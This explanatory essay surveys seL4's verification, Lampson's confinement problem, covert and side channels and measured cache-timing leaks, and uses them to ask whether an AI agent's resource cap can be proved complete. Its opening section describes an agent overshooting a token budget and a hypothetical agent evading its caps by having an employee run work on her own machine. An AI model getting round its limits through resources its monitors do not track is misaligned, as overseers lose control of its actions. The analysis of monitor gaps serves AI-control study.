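# Side channels, covert channels and hardware faults in formally verified systems, and what they show about proving an AI agent's resource cap complete

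## What is a resource cap, and what can a proof about a computer system promise?

A resource cap limits how much of certain listed quantities an AI agent may hold or use. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, querying websites or paying for services. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare suppliers and caps it at 50 dollars, two hours of computing time and 1,000 network requests. A separate piece of software tracks the agent's use of all three and halts it when any of them runs out.

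Companies already have a reason to want such caps, which is cost. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, open with an engineering team that left four agents running on a research job. Two of the agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan's remedy is a list. Each entry names a resource, such as calls to outside services, web searches, seconds of computing time, dollars, or tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and gives it a budget bᵢ. If cᵢ(t) is what the agent has consumed of resource i by time t, the agent is within its contract as long as

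cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i on the list.

A cap might also improve safety. If an agent can do great damage only by acquiring large resources, then limiting its resources limits the damage, whatever its goals and however capable it is. But this argument requires more than the inequality.

### Staying under the limits, and having the right list

The safety argument depends on two separate claims. The first, compliance, is that the agent stays under every listed limit. The second, completeness, is that the list covers every quantity through which the agent could have a large effect.

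Keeping an agent within a token cap is mostly a matter of careful accounting, but the result depends on when the tokens are counted. In Ye and Tan's system, the token count is available only after a call to the model finishes, so the monitor can prevent the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a host program outside the agent must authorise tokens before the work begins. The host moves each grant from a common pool into an account for that piece of work, and it suspends ordinary execution if a request fails its conditions. Retrying, restarting or renaming the work does not produce a second grant.

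None of this bears on whether the cap is complete. Suppose the agent comparing suppliers writes to an employee and asks her to run a large comparison on her own machine, and she does. The agent has spent no money and used hardly any computing time and one network request, and every counter is correct. Her time, her computer and her willingness to help are unmodeled resources, meaning things the agent can use that the description of the system leaves out. The company could add a fourth limit, on messages to staff, which would deal with this case but give no reason to think the list of limits was then complete.

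Ye and Tan offer their list as a set of common dimensions and do not say that it is complete. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead lists money, time, computing and risk, where risk means the probability of an irreversible error. It is not obvious how to meter risk, or whether it belongs with the other three.

Computer security is the natural place to ask whether a list can be proved complete. For half a century, people in the field have been proving things about what programs can and cannot do to one another, and then finding out what the proofs left out.

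### Models, assumptions and proof checkers

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a model of a system has a stated property. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is a precise statement of the property. An assumption is something the proof takes as given, so people have to check it by other means, such as testing or inspection.

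A program can fail even when the proof of its correctness is sound, as happened with binary search. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and divides by two. Jon Bentley proved such a program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug. An ordinary integer in Java can be at most 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. When the sum of the two positions exceeds that limit, it wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist.

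The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which hardly anyone had in the 1980s. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Halving the sum of two numbers gives their average in mathematics, where there is no largest number, but on a computer there is a largest number, and the sum can exceed it. Bloch then published a fix for C and C++, and a reader pointed out that it relied on another assumption about overflowing sums that the C standard does not guarantee.

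Proofs about whole systems run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for a person to check reliably, so researchers write them in a formal language and give them to a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. Checkers can now handle very large proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines in the language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate of correctness, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports four checks: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. The criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to how much assurance that claim gives.

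Proof checkers are programs too, and can have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, refers to two postmortems on faults in Lean's own checker, both from August 2026, and announces four additional checkers, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, gives the reason for using several: a bug in one is hopefully absent from the next. (Lean's developers call the core of their checker a "kernel". Everywhere below, the word has its older meaning, which comes shortly.)

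Those four checks are enough for a theorem about prime numbers. A theorem about a computer is proved about a description of the machine, so it also matters whether the physical machine matches that description. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025), an introduction to the best-known verified operating-system component, lists three assumptions behind the component's proofs: the hardware behaves as expected, the specification means what its readers think it means, and the proof checker is correct. Heiser worries least about the checker, but the hardware assumption can fail. For example, memory chips can have a fault called Rowhammer, in which activity in one part of the memory changes data in another. When that happens, a proof that assumes memory keeps what programs store in it guarantees nothing.

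Heiser argues that machine-checked proof at least forces assumptions into the open, because a proof that depends on an unstated assumption will not go through. That is true of any assumption the proof uses, but a proof never uses assumptions about things its model leaves out. If a model has no clock, for example, no proof about it will require the assumption that timing leaks no information. The seL4 Foundation concedes in *What the Proofs Assume* that proofs about secrecy cover only the channels visible in the model.

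### What a kernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privilege and keeps programs apart. Processors have at least two modes. In kernel mode, software has direct access to all the hardware. In user mode, where applications run, a program can use the hardware only as the operating system permits, and it needs the kernel to open a file or send a message. Kernels have also always enforced resource caps on ordinary programs. The kernel limits how much memory and processor time a program gets and how many files it can open. If the program exceeds a limit, the kernel refuses the request or shuts the program down.

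The kernel is an obvious thing to verify because a mistake there can undo every protection above it, but its size can make verification difficult. Heiser puts the Linux kernel at around 20 million lines of code and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel, which keeps only the minimum in kernel mode and leaves the rest to ordinary programs, needs about ten thousand lines, which is small enough for a proof to be feasible.

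### The confinement problem

Even if the kernel works and no program can read or change data without permission, a program that has permission to read data may still leak it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who hands confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns. For example, a program that calculates taxes must see its user's income. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence, but if it does its job perfectly and also passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of the leak. The confinement problem is Lampson's name for the task of constraining a service so that it cannot leak data.

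He listed the ways that he could think of for the data to get out. The service might keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send a message. Less obviously, the service can encode information in the amount of the bill, because the owner receives a copy. If the system stops anyone from reading a file while someone else is writing to it, one program can detect whether another has the file open. Each check gives a yes or a no, and a series of them can encode any message. Lastly, a service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running alongside can detect the changes in its own speed.

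Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program may call no other program. He dismissed it as impractical because programs need the kernel (he wrote "supervisor"), and some of the leaks run through kernel services that look harmless. The kernel therefore has to be trustworthy, which in his account means listing every possible channel and then blocking each one. He proposed blocking channels by a principle he called masking. The customer specifies the bill or the load on the machine in advance, and the kernel makes the confined program conform, slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses if necessary. But he had no method for listing the channels. He wrote that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own examples as the full set for the sake of argument. Masking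 can't block a channel that nobody has thought of, so confinement depends on the list being complete.

He also mentioned a less demanding option, tolerating a channel but limiting how fast it can carry information. How much protection this gives depends on the secret. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, points out that a person's most valuable information may be a 512-bit encryption key. A channel carrying one bit per second would leak that key in under nine minutes.

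Millen had just finished proving that an experimental security kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules for stopping information from passing from higher levels of secrecy to lower ones. At a meeting with the development team, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a program at a high level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota, which is a resource cap. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing". No one reported a mistake in his proof.

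### Kinds of channel

Later writers distinguish covert channels from side channels. A covert channel is a path for deliberately passing information through a mechanism not meant for communication, as when a housekeeper leaves one blind half down to tell an accomplice that the family is away. A side channel is a path by which a program leaks information unintentionally through its ordinary operation, much as post piling up on the doorstep shows a burglar that the house is empty. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Protection* that a covert channel shows the worst case for how much information can get through, because sender and receiver cooperate. They add that an ingenious attacker may find a way to use the same mechanism as a side channel.

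A second distinction concerns what carries the information. A storage channel works through stored values: the blind stays half down until someone looks at it, and a full disk stays full. A timing channel works through how long things take. Someone who switches on the kettle in a shared kitchen and hears it boil after twenty seconds knows that a flatmate was there a few minutes ago. Computers have a great many such kettles. A cache, for example, is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and a program that times its own requests can tell whether another program has lately pushed its data out. The two distinctions are independent of each other. The blind is a covert storage channel; the kettle, unless the flatmates have an arrangement, is a timing channel and a side channel. (Lampson himself used "covert" more narrowly, and counted storage separately.)

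The boundary between storage and timing channels is not always sharp, and Millen jokes that the field never quite worked it out. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ greatly in how much they slow a system. In his 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded, according to Purdue University's lecture notes, that a system can close its storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels, in Lampson's sense, would reduce performance unreasonably. Each program would need a virtual time that depended only on its own activity, and users could still time the programs with a wall clock.

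Covert channels are hard to list because they are seldom faults. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Designers added file locks to protect files, quotas to share out the disk, and caches to save time, but programs could also communicate through them. The designers controlled every means of communication on their list, namely files and messages, but they left these mechanisms off it because they had added them for other purposes. A list of capped resources for an AI agent could have the same kind of omission, though the agent's designers have to list the means of having a large effect on the world, while Lampson only had to list the means of passing on a message.

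## What has been proved about the seL4 kernel, and what does the proof leave out?

seL4 is a microkernel that runs in national security systems and, since 2024, in mass-produced electric cars. On 29 July 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code matches its specification. They still celebrate the date, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes the occasion as the removal of the last "sorry", the word that marks a theorem someone has assumed and not yet proved. Since then they have added proofs about security on one side and about the machine code on the other.

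### Five descriptions of one kernel

The proofs connect several descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract is a set of security properties. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means it can't learn it without authorisation. seL4 represents authorisation with capabilities, which are tokens that each refer to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and carry certain rights to it. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs can't forge them.

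The abstract specification comes next, with 4,970 lines in the language of the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. It specifies the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the kernel), but not how the kernel produces it. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is below that. The binary, the string of numbers that the processor executes, is last.

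A compiler produces the binary from the C code, and compilers have bugs. C is also ambiguous enough that the same line could have one meaning in the proof and another in the binary. The team did not verify the compiler, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that tries to prove, function by function, that the compiler's output agrees with the C code. The tool succeeded for every function in the original proof when the compiler optimised lightly. At the optimisation level the developers normally used, it succeeded at that time for 214 of 266 functions. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists the result for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

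The relation between neighbouring levels is refinement. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, treat a kernel as a machine that moves from state to state as events arrive, such as system calls or interrupts. (An interrupt is a signal from a device or a timer that makes the processor stop and attend to it.) Let execution(M, s, e) be the set of states in which machine M can end up if it starts in state s and goes through the sequence of events e. A concrete machine C refines an abstract machine A if

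execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e) for every s and every e.

This means the code never does anything the specification does not allow. The definition uses sets because a specification can leave choices open. For example, it might allow the kernel to use any free slot in a table, and code that always uses the lowest free slot would refine that specification.

If no run that the specification allows ends in a crash, then no run of the code does either. The same holds for any other property that can be checked one run at a time, which saves a great deal of work. The original correctness proof took around 25 person-years, though Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives a figure of 11 that excludes the general tools the team built. In *seL4 enforces integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved integrity for the much simpler abstract specification and used refinement to extend the result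 to the C code. This took them less than one person-year.

### What it means to keep a secret

To check integrity, one compares the state before a step with the state after it and confirms that the running program has changed nothing it shouldn't. Confidentiality is harder to state, because a change in a program's memory does not show what the program learned. Klein and colleagues explain that one has to imagine a second run that differs from the first only in the secret, and ask whether the program could tell the two apart. If it can't, it has learned nothing about the secret. This is the idea behind noninterference, the property that what one part of a system does makes no difference to what another part can observe, except where policy allows it.

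The formal version divides the system into partitions, each a group of programs with their memory and the kernel data that belongs to them. The notation q ⇝ p means that the policy lets partition q send information to partition p. A policy may let a secret partition send to a censor, and the censor send to the outside world, without letting the secret partition send there directly. The notation s ∼ₚ t means that the states s and t look the same to p, so they agree on everything that p may read and everything that the kernel may reveal to it.

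Now take any two states s and t that the system can reach, and let q be the partition that is running in s. Suppose that

- s ∼ₚ t;
- s and t agree on the private data of the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides what runs next, so that q is running in t too;
- if q ⇝ p, then s and t also look the same to q.

Noninterference requires that s′ ∼ₚ t′ for every state s′ the system could reach in one step from s and every state t′ it could reach in one step from t.

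Everything else in s and t can differ in any way, including the secrets of every partition that is not allowed to send to p, without changing what p can observe.

Murray and colleagues proved that this condition on single steps is equivalent to a property of whole runs, which they call nonleakage. Nonleakage is weaker than some classical versions of noninterference, because p may learn how many steps the other partitions have taken. In the version of seL4 they verified, partitions take turns on a fixed timetable. The team assumes everyone knows the timetable, in which case the number of steps reveals nothing new.

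### Why refinement can lose a secret

Suppose a specification includes a service that returns a bit but leaves open whether it is 0 or 1, perhaps because the bit was meant to be random. An implementation could return one bit of another partition's encryption key. The specification allows either value, so this implementation is a correct refinement even though it leaks the key. Refinement doesn't rule out the leak because it restricts each run separately, and secrecy depends on how two runs compare. Klein and colleagues give a one-line code example of this kind.

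The definition above avoids this problem by requiring s′ and t′ to look the same to p for every possible pair of outcomes. If the specification leaves the bit open, one outcome is 0 and another is 1, p can see the difference, and the specification fails the test, even though a truly random bit would have been harmless. If a specification passes, so does every implementation of it, because the implementation's outcomes are a subset of the specification's, and every pair of those already looks the same to p. Morgan (2007) instead changed the definition of refinement, so that a correct implementation must also preserve an observer's ignorance of the secret.

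The seL4 team's choice means that the specification can't leave open anything a user program could see, and seL4's specification left a good deal open. By 2012 the team had proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the specification, in under 15 person-months. For the remaining functions, the specification was too vague about where the kernel got its information to tell whether a secret was involved. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, a separate, more definite specification would have duplicated about 98% of the old one. So the team instead replaced the open choices with placeholders, and filled them in one way for proofs about secrecy and another way for everything else.

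### Channels that the proof brought to light

The team completed the proof in 2013. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, report about 51 person-months of work over 21 months, for a kernel with 8,830 lines of C. Roughly 26 of those months went on the security proof and 23 on making the specification more definite. (Klein and colleagues later gave a total of 40.7.)

The threat model is a single-processor machine in a physically secure place, with hardware that its owners trust. It assumes that once the system has started, all user programs are malicious and working together. These attackers know the configuration and the kernel's code, and lack only the contents of other partitions. They can run any instructions and attempt any system call. The threat model excludes what they might learn from timing.

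A proof of this kind provides a method for listing the channels in a system, within the limits of its model. Lampson, writing forty years earlier, had no such method. For each system call, the team had to show either that the calling partition was entitled to the data the kernel reads, or that the data does not affect anything the partition can see. If there is a channel that nobody has thought of, this step of the proof will fail.

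This happened with the deletion of objects. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. If a program gives up its own capability, what the kernel does next depends on whether another partition still holds one, so the program could learn something about that partition. Nobody had explicitly considered this before, and Murray and colleagues write that some of the channels surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. They dealt with this one by adding the assumption that whoever sets up the system puts a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions in a container that no partition can reach. The copies can never disappear, so no partition ever holds the last capability to an object that partitions share. The team then had to prove that this removed the channel.

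They also found that the kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Again they left the code alone and added an assumption, this time that every interrupt except the timer's is switched off. Software that controls a device must then check it repeatedly for new events. This is common practice in high-security systems, and it seemed preferable to rewriting the kernel's interrupt code.

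In several other places, the kernel used data that appeared in the C code but not in the abstract specification to make choices that user programs could see. The specification left these choices open, as it did with the unexplained bit, so the proof could not be completed. In these cases the team added the missing data to the specification, repaired the correctness and integrity proofs to match, and then proved that no secret reached the user program.

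Only the scheduler required a substantial change to the kernel. The team had known from the start that the original scheduler could leak information through its decisions about what to run next, so they replaced it with one that gives each partition a fixed slot in turn. They had also expected a problem with messages whose sender waits until the receiver is ready, since the sender then learns something about the receiver. They adjusted the policy so that if two partitions share such a channel, it counts information as flowing both ways, and the proof shows that the information goes no further than those two.

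The theorem that came out of all this has the form

The proof shows that the seL4 kernel satisfies nonleakage if the kernel's data is in order at the start, the capabilities match the policy, only the timer can interrupt, and spare copies exist.

Requiring spare copies and switched-off interrupts reduces the number of systems the theorem covers, but the kernel still deletes objects and delivers interrupts as it did before. Someone who runs seL4 with device interrupts switched on has the same verified code, but the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover their system. Murray and colleagues write that, apart from the changes to the code, the proof "makes seL4 no more secure than it was to begin with". They regard it as evidence about the kernel and as precise instructions for setting it up.

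### What the proofs take for granted

The theorem's four conditions are part of the mathematics. The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of the other assumptions, which are outside it.

Some of the assumptions concern parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. On ARM processors, these include about 340 lines of assembly language, a notation close to machine code, which mostly handle entering and leaving the kernel. Another 1,200 lines of code start the kernel and set up its data. People have reviewed all this code by hand, and in principle someone could verify it, as other research groups have done with similar code.

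The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, has not been tampered with, and stays within its operating conditions. The kernel must correctly manage the caches and the processor's store of recent address translations, and the model assumes that this management does not affect the kernel's behaviour. Another assumption is that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Many devices, such as network cards, can also write to memory directly, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes it into account.

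The entry on virtual memory concerns whether a list of conditions is complete. Virtual memory is the hardware mechanism that translates the addresses programs use into physical ones, and the kernel relies on it to keep programs apart. The kernel's own memory accesses also go through it, so a mistake in the translation tables could change what the kernel reads. The proofs treat memory as simple and stable while the kernel is running. To justify this, the team worked out by hand what the kernel must do for memory to behave that way, and proved that the kernel does it. The checker confirmed each proof but could not confirm that the team had thought of every condition. The Foundation writes, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

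The last entry, which applies only to confidentiality, is the assumption that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels. The Foundation adds, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but because the assumption is false, its conclusion covers only the channels in the model. The Foundation regards this as normal for proofs about information flow, which in its view can never be absolute.

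The main thing the proof leaves out is time. Programs in the model can measure time only by counting timer interrupts. Murray and colleagues name some timing channels that they say certainly exist in seL4. One arises because partitions share caches. Another arises because the kernel ignores interrupts while it is working, so a system call still running at the end of one partition's slot can delay the start of the next. They left these channels open because the remedies slow the system down, and how much speed to give up depends on what the system is for. Other researchers have since measured how much information such channels can carry.

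### A register that the kernel never reads

The proof leaves out time, and Murray and colleagues describe a case in which it would also miss a stored value. Suppose somebody adapts seL4 to a new processor with some extra registers (small storage locations inside the processor) that user programs can use and the kernel never reads. When the kernel switches from one partition to another, it is supposed to clear everything the old partition might have left behind, but the person who adapted it forgot about the extra registers. One partition can then leave a number in one of them for the next partition to pick up, which is a very obvious covert channel.

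The proof could still hold despite the new register. Noninterference compares what p can observe in two states, and a state in the proof includes only what is in the model: memory, the registers that the team knew about, and the kernel's data. The new register isn't in the model, so the proof treats two states that differ only in that register as the same state. Refinement doesn't reveal the omission either, because the C code never refers to the register and so nothing in the code conflicts with the specification.

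The proof did catch the kernel's hidden choices. The specification omitted relevant data there too, but the kernel read that data and acted on it, so its behaviour varied in a way the specification couldn't account for. Klein and colleagues remark that, perhaps surprisingly, a storage channel missing from the specification can escape the proof only if the kernel never touches it. Such a channel could be an undocumented processor feature or a forgotten register.

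This case falls under the proof's assumption that the hardware is correct, meaning that it matches the model. Murray and colleagues also assume that user programs have no sources of information except memory and the registers in the model. Someone therefore has to check the model against the actual processor, which requires knowing everything the processor contains.

The software that enforces an AI agent's resource cap could have the same problem. If the agent uses a resource that is not on the list, such as the employee's machine in the earlier example, the software will detect it only if that use changes a quantity the software reads.

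### How the proofs have held up

Murray and colleagues observe that the history of computer security is full of published proofs that somebody later broke. They say this can happen because the proof is logically invalid, because its assumptions are unrealistic, or because the property proved is too weak or doesn't mean what people thought it meant.

There is little sign of invalid logic in seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. This is the project's own count, but the code is open and many people have had reason to inspect it. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the unverified parts of its verified versions. The Foundation lists these classes as hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions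 and the kernel's startup code.

One of these defects came to light in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describes a way the kernel could crash on 32-bit ARM processors, because it failed to check that memory was still in use before carrying out certain cache operations on it. The correctness proof implies that the kernel never crashes as long as the proof's assumptions hold. According to the release notes, verified versions were affected too, because the proofs assume that cache operations are correct. That assumption was false here, so the crash did not contradict the theorem.

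For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of the code in verified versions that the proofs do not cover, and also fixed faults in unverified versions. They thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. The proofs make such an audit easier, because auditors can concentrate on what the proofs leave out.

"Verified seL4" may also refer to a particular version, because which proofs apply depends on the processor and the settings. One ARMv7 version has the full set of proofs, from confidentiality down to the binary. For the 64-bit Intel architecture, the Foundation lists only functional correctness, and that proof excludes the fast path, a hand-tuned shortcut for passing messages. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM only in August 2026. Heiser notes that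 the proofs still apply only to a single processor core, though work on several cores is in progress. Bugs in the unverified versions show why the proofs matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports one in the support for virtual machines on Intel-type processors that could crash the kernel and had been there since version 4.0.0.

seL4 satisfies nonleakage, but that property means less than its name might suggest. It does not cover timing, so seL4 could still leak information through timing channels.

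### The specification and the manual

Most of the omissions so far are at the bottom of the chain, where the code meets the hardware, but there is also one at the top. Programmers who write software for seL4 work from the reference manual, which describes in English what each system call does, rather than from the abstract specification's 4,970 lines of Isabelle. Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) that nobody has proved that the specification matches those descriptions. He calls this the kernel–userland gap, userland being everything that runs outside the kernel.

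To prove such a match, one first turns each description into a precise statement of the form "if this holds before the call, then that holds after it". This is hardest for calls that have to wait, such as when a program asks to receive a signal and none has arrived. To the programmer this is a single event in which the program makes the call and later has its signal. But the specification describes what happens each time the processor enters the kernel, which it does at least twice here. The kernel puts the program to sleep when it makes the request, and wakes it when another program sends the signal. Any number of interrupts and system calls unrelated to either program may occur in between. A proof has to join all of these together and show that nothing in between disturbed the sleeping program's data.

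Sison found no published kernel verification that had attempted this for a call that waits on another program. The closest was the CertiKOS project's proof about a call that waits for input or output. He reports that proofs for some of seL4's calls are almost complete. Daum, Billing and Klein had earlier worked on the same boundary in *Concerned with the Unprivileged*. They strengthened the original correctness theorem because it described the kernel's surroundings only coarsely.

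The gap already affects other proofs. Researchers have verified the main loop of the Microkit, a library that makes seL4 easier to use, on the assumption that the kernel's calls behave as the manual describes. Others have proved that the kernel's code matches its specification. Each result is sound, but they can't yet be combined into a proof about a program running on the kernel, because no proof connects the manual to the specification. Sison gives no example of the manual and the specification disagreeing.

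Proofs of this kind can cover every property that someone writes down. Heiser thinks no proof could show that a specification has all the properties people expect, because an expectation is informal until someone states it. The team has kept adding properties one at a time, and also tests the verified code to find out whether the kernel behaves as its developers intended.

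## How much leaked through the timing channels the proof left out?

The proofs about seL4 could not show how large its timing channels were, because the approach behind them "has no concept of time", according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). Researchers had to measure the channels by timing programs on real chips.

### How one program slows another down

A cache holds data in small blocks called lines, often 32 or 64 bytes long. The address of a piece of data determines which small group of lines it can go into. When that group is full, new data replaces old data, even if the old data belongs to another program.

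Suppose a payroll program and a game take turns on one processor core, and the system's policy forbids them to communicate. The game fills the cache with its data during its turn. If the payroll program then works through a large file, it pushes much of the game's data out, and the game runs slowly in its next turn while it fetches the data again. If the payroll program has little to do, the game runs at full speed. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, and both compute correct results, but the game's speed depends on what the payroll program did.

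The game can get information from this only if it can detect that it is running slowly. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) uses John Wray's 1991 account, in which a timing channel exists whenever the receiver has two clocks, meaning any independent sources of events, and the sender controls their relative rate. The game's own progress is one clock, and the regular tick at which the kernel switches programs is the other. When the payroll program has pushed out the game's data, the game gets through less work per tick, which it can detect only by comparing the two clocks.

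Wray's account also suggests three ways to close a timing channel: leave the receiver with a single clock, stop the sender from influencing the clocks, or add random noise to them. A program can always use its own progress as a clock, so leaving it with one clock means removing every other source of time. Adding noise is a poor remedy. For a channel carrying 12 bits per observation, Cock and colleagues calculated that cutting the capacity by more than a factor of ten would take enough noise to slow the whole system badly.

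### Measuring a channel in bits

To measure a channel, researchers write a test program that sends known symbols and another that records what it observes. They count how often each observation y follows each symbol x, which gives an estimate of the probability p(y|x). The table of these probabilities is the channel matrix. Mutual information is the average amount that one observation reveals about the symbol:

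I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ],

where the sum runs over all symbols and observations. If the observations don't depend on the symbol, then p(y|x) = p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. If the sender picks among four equally likely symbols and each always produces its own distinct observation, then p(y|x) is 1 and p(y) is ¼, and the mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

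A sender might get more through by using some symbols more often than others. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of frequencies can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x).

Cock and colleagues report channel capacity. In the published 2019 version of *Time Protection*, Ge and colleagues instead report mutual information for equally frequent symbols, because an average is easier to estimate reliably than a maximum.

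Both quantities are amounts per symbol, so to get a rate one also needs to know how often the sender can send. In one of Ge and colleagues' tests, two programs on an Intel chip had separate parts of the cache for their own data but shared one copy of the seL4 kernel. The sender had four symbols: three different system calls, and doing nothing. The calls left different traces in the cache as the kernel handled them, and the receiver could partly tell them apart. It learned 0.79 bits per round out of a possible 2. A round took 2 milliseconds, so the rate was

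0.79 bits ÷ 0.002 seconds = 395 bits per second,

which is enough to transmit a 1,024-bit encryption key in under three seconds. The sender did nothing except make system calls that it was allowed to make. When each partition had its own copy of the kernel, the figure fell to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per round.

### Two thousand hours of observation

Cock and colleagues made the first large set of timing-channel measurements on seL4, collecting about 2,000 hours of observations over a year on five Arm chips and one Intel chip released between 2005 and 2012. Without countermeasures, the cache channel on the Arm chips carried between 1,400 and 2,400 bits per second. The highest figure came from the Exynos4412, a Samsung chip from 2012, where the receiver made 333 observations a second and learned about 7 bits from each. At that rate, a 1,024-bit key would leak in less than half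 a second.

They then partitioned the cache. Because the address of a piece of data determines where it can go in the cache, a kernel can choose each program's memory so that two programs never compete for the same lines. This works for large caches, but the smallest ones, next to the core, can't be divided this way, so the kernel emptied them whenever it switched partitions. A channel of 27 bits per second remained on the Exynos chip.

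Some of this came from the programs still competing for the processor's store of recent address translations. Emptying that store as well brought the rate down to 25 bits per second. Sampling noise could explain at most 13 of those, so a channel remained, and Cock and colleagues could not find its source. The countermeasures had cut the channel by a factor of more than 90, but at 25 bits per second the key would in theory still leak in about 41 seconds, and most keys stay in use for much longer than that.

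They also tried to take away one of the receiver's clocks by making the kernel switch programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. This was meant to keep the tick in step with the program's own progress, and it helps only where a program has no other way to tell the time. On the oldest chip, from 2005, it reduced the channel from 1,400 bits per second to 0.1, the lowest rate they could measure. On the newer Exynos, 400 bits per second remained. That chip did not stop exactly on the count. It seemed to stop only at a pause in the instruction stream, and such pauses are more frequent when data is missing from the cache, so the sender could still influence the tick.

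One channel was previously unknown. A processor guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start on the next instructions early. On a Texas Instruments chip from 2011, a wrong guess apparently made one of the processor's internal counters miss a single cycle. The counter's rate relative to real time therefore depended on what programs did, and comparing the two gave a channel that carried 1,100 bits per second. (The introduction to *The Last Mile* refers to the instruction counter, but the section with the measurement describes the cycle counter.) Cock and colleagues had expected this counter to be an accurate clock. A kernel can close the channel by giving each program its own virtual counter.

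Timing can also leak information to someone who shares no hardware with the sender. Cock and colleagues repeated a known attack on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which an eavesdropper tries to tell two encrypted messages apart by a server's response time. From a neighbouring machine, the eavesdropper was right almost every time. From Oregon, with the server in Sydney, the eavesdropper was still right a little over 60% of the time from a single observation, despite the random delay on a 12,000-kilometre route. Guessing would give 50%. With a later version of OpenSSL, which was supposed to take constant time, an eavesdropper on a neighbouring machine was still right 62% of the time. Using seL4 to hold each reply until a scheduled moment reduced this to 57%, with less delay than OpenSSL's own fix.

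### Separating a leak from noise

A finite sample of channel measurements will usually show some mutual information even when there is no channel. Similarly, if two people each toss a fair coin a hundred times, one may get 48 heads and the other 53, which could be mistaken for a difference between the coins.

To estimate how much mutual information could appear through noise alone, Ge and colleagues randomly reassign their observations to the symbols. This keeps the observed values but removes any connection with what the sender sent, so any mutual information that remains is noise. They repeat this 100 times and use the results to calculate M₀, the limit below which 95% of measurements would fall if nothing were leaking. They conclude that there is a leak if the real measurement, M, is above M₀ and is at least 1 millibit, the resolution of their tool. Cock and colleagues use a stricter threshold,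 the largest apparent capacity among 1,000 simulated channels that carry nothing.

Ge and colleagues used this test to evaluate time protection, an experimental set of kernel mechanisms that partition or reset the hardware that programs share. They ran it on an Intel Haswell processor (x86) and an Arm Cortex-A9, with the sender and receiver taking turns on one core. The table gives their published results in millibits per symbol, with the noise limit M₀ in brackets.

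| Hardware component | x86, before | x86, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Level-1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Store of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
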